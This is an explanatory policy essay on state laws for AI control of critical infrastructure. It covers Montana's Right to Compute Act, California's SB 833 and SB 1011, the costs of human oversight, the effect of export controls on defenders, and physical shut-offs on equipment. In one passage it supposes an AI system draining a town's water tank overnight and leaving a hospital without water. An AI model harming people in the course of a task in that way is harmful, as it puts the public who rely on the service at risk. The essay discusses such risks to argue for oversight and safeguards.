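Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, mainly limits government restrictions on computing. As introduced, the bill also required infrastructure operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The remaining section, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025), requires operators to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. They must write it "after deploying the system", but the section sets no deadline, so a water company could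 put AI in control of its tank before writing a policy.

California's SB 833 originally declared that the state would prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. The latest text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), instead requires a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve its actions beforehand. It covers only state agencies, so it would not apply to most utilities. An agency could also switch to periodic reviews if its own oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation. Prior approval slows down almost any system that acts often, so the exception could easily cover the systems for which the rule matters most.

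The state Senate approved the bill, but an Assembly committee held it on August 13, 2026, and the legislative session ended on August 31. A second bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, SB 1011, would have covered electricity and gas utilities. It would have required people to be involved in high-risk AI decisions (DiFeliciantonio (2026), *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). It went to the inactive file in May at McNerney's request (LegiScan (2026), *CA SB1011*).

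### Should the limits be binding?

The main argument for binding rules is that the people who decide on safeguards don't bear most of the harm when safeguards are missing. If an AI system drains a town's water tank overnight, the hospital has no water, but the water company loses only a little revenue, so it will tend to spend less on prevention than the town would want. McNerney also argued that California has no standard approach to human oversight of AI in infrastructure, which leaves each agency to invent its own.

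AI companies have a similar problem, because a company that refuses dangerous requests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It already pays for strict safeguards, so it would benefit if its competitors had to do the same, but the argument is valid regardless of who makes it.

Cost is the most common objection. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 833 estimated that the state fire agency might have to spend hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, although the agency reported that it already had people overseeing its AI tools. That range is plausible, because real-time monitoring around the clock takes about five people per post, or $500,000 a year if each costs $100,000. EU lawmakers also found that complying with the AI Act was a heavier burden than they had expected. A utility with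 ten employees would have to pay a fine for poor security from the same budget it needs for the repairs.

Rules can also slow defenders. The export controls of June 2026 took Mythos 5 away from the organisations Anthropic had chosen to defend important software. Some American organisations got it back after two weeks, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still working to restore access for its foreign partners. Attackers could use other models the whole time. This was an emergency order, and a law with a proper process might do less damage, but any rule that restricts powerful models has to account for the defenders who want them too.

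The third objection is that foreign attackers won't obey these limits. A criminal abroad who runs an open-weight model will ignore Montana or California law, and may be beyond the reach of American police. This is a serious weakness in rules about who may use AI and in rules that bind only the leading AI companies.

Rules about equipment have much less of this problem. If the law required a separate high-level shut-off on every large tank, the shut-off would work whoever sent the command, including an attacker abroad. The same is true of a duty to list every remote connection and remove any that nobody needs. Such rules would cost money too, but a state could limit them to places where the worst outcome is serious and pay for the work at small utilities. A float switch and a day of an engineer's time would cost far less than having someone watch an AI system around the clock.
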